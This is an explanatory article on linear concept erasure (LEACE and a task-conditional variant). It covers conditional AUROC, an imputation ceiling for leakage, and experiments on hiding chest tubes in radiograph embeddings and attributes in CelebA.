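P_C is the perpendicular projection onto the space spanned by Σₓ^(−1/2)c₁ and Σₓ^(−1/2)c₀. The method removes up to two directions because the gender difference among nurses may not be parallel to the one among professors. In the additive model, both differences are multiples of v, so the method removes exactly the "female" shift. Like conditional estimation, it relies on within-group mean differences, so it is noisy when a minority cell is small.

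Fitting the transformation requires labels for both attributes. After that, the same formula applies to every activation, without requiring the person's profession.

### Why a probe at chance is not enough

A common check after erasure is to train a new linear probe for the concept and see whether it does better than chance. On the data used to fit LEACE, this probe always has an AUROC of 0.5 because LEACE makes the class means equal. This result doesn't show whether the concept can still be predicted on new data, by nonlinear classifiers, or within task groups.

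In the table of guarded scores, women and men have the same average, so a linear probe trained on everyone cannot use the scores to predict gender. But among nurses, men average 1 and women 0.45, so anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can use the score to guess their gender.

A concept can also remain readable within task groups even when its label is uncorrelated with the task label. Suppose that gender and profession are independent coin flips, and the activation is a single number that equals 1 when exactly one of "nurse" and "female" is true. This number is independent of gender, but together with profession it determines gender.

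He and colleagues therefore use conditional AUROC. They compute how well a classifier ranks the concept within each task group, then average the results, weighted by the number of pairs each group contributes. A value of 0.5 means the classifier found nothing beyond the task label, though a better classifier might still find something. Good performance in one group could also offset bad performance in another, so they recommend also reporting each group separately.

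They also calculate how well the task label predicts the concept by itself, which they call the imputation ceiling:

ceiling = ½ + |β|/2

To see why, suppose we pick a woman and a man at random and guess that the woman is the nurse. The chance that only the woman is a nurse is exactly β higher than the chance that only the man is. If both or neither are nurses, a coin flip decides whether the guess counts as right. The guess is therefore right with probability ½ + β/2, or about 0.77 for the 1,000 biographies.

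If activations contain no information about gender beyond what profession provides, no classifier can exceed this ceiling, so a higher AUROC proves that there is extra leakage. A lower AUROC does not rule out extra leakage, because erasure may have hidden the information about profession from the classifier while leaving gender readable within each profession.

### Chest tubes in radiographs

He and colleagues tested the methods on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the concept to hide was a chest tube, which shows that the patient has been treated. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also show a pneumothorax, which gives a β of about 0.77 and a ceiling of 0.886.

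The activations came from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest radiographs. To look for leakage, the researchers trained both logistic regression and a small neural network to detect tubes, and kept whichever did better on validation data. The table gives AUROC on new patients:

| | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis (conditional AUROC) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
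| Tube, same diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, a detector can still identify tubes from the activations among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. LEACE nevertheless passes both of the usual checks. A linear probe on the fitting data is at chance, and the best detector scores 0.804 across all patients, which is below the ceiling.

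LEACE also reduced the linear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax by 0.176, and 73% of this loss came from mixed pairs, in which only one patient has a tube. Treated pneumothoraces became harder to detect than untreated ones, as expected from the offset. Task-conditional LEACE reduced the loss to 0.042 with almost the same conditional AUROC. Some of this gain could have come from letting the classifier use the tube as a shortcut, but AUROC was also higher among patients without tubes (0.854 compared with 0.808).

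The two methods leak about equally among patients with the same diagnosis, but task-conditional LEACE leaks more when all patients are combined (0.857 compared with 0.804). This pattern is consistent with task-conditional LEACE leaving the link between tubes and diagnosis in place.

Neither method comes close to hiding the tubes from a neural network. Task-conditional LEACE does not even hide them from logistic regression on new patients, where the conditional AUROC is 0.624, probably because only about 100 training images showed a tube without a pneumothorax. When the researchers fitted both methods on the same images they then released, logistic regression scored 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnosis groups after task-conditional LEACE, and 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. Fitting on the released images largely removes the sampling error, so the remaining signal after LEACE is mostly the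 leakage that the theory predicts.

The researchers also tested the confound regression that Snoek and colleagues examined, as a privacy measure for medical images. In the additive model, the regression changes the tube's shift from v to v − (v + βu) = −βu, which marks treated patients in a new way. The neural network's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 on the original activations to 0.944 after the regression, so the tubes became easier to detect.

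### Weaker correlations in CelebA

The radiographs provide only one pair of attributes, and their correlation is unusually strong. He and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, using four general-purpose image encoders. Values of |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684, but most were small, and the mean was only 0.226 in the most correlated third of the pairs.

After LEACE, the conditional AUROC averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the encoder. Its excess over 0.5 was 91.5% to 97.3% of the excess before LEACE. Nearly all of what remained was nonlinear information, which LEACE does not try to remove. For the image encoder CLIP, logistic regression had a conditional AUROC of only 0.579 overall and 0.619 for the most correlated third of the pairs.

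LEACE also reduced the task performance of linear classifiers only slightly on average. Mixed pairs lowered the task AUROC by 0.011 to 0.014, and by 0.031 to 0.039 in the most correlated third. The formula with Φ predicted these losses from the original activations with an average error of about 0.003, so researchers can estimate the loss before they erase anything. On the radiographs, the formula overestimated the loss from mixed pairs, predicting 0.146 when the actual loss was 0.128.

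In the most correlated third of the 85 pairs, task-conditional LEACE avoided about two thirds of the mixed-pair loss. In the least correlated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. The average improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The results therefore support using the method only when the correlation is strong, as it is between tubes and collapsed lungs.

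### Nonlinear erasure

Stronger erasure methods also target nonlinear information. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) repeatedly trains a neural network to detect the concept and changes each activation to make detection harder. To protect other concepts, it allows changes only along directions in which similar natural activations vary. Its best version, which starts with LEACE, removed more information about the concept than earlier nonlinear methods did under the same limit on damage to other concepts.

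The same conflict would arise with a perfect method of this kind, because He and colleagues' proof has a nonlinear version. Suppose the activations are independent of gender but still contain information about profession. If gender and profession are correlated, anyone who knows a person's profession can then learn something more about their gender from the activations.
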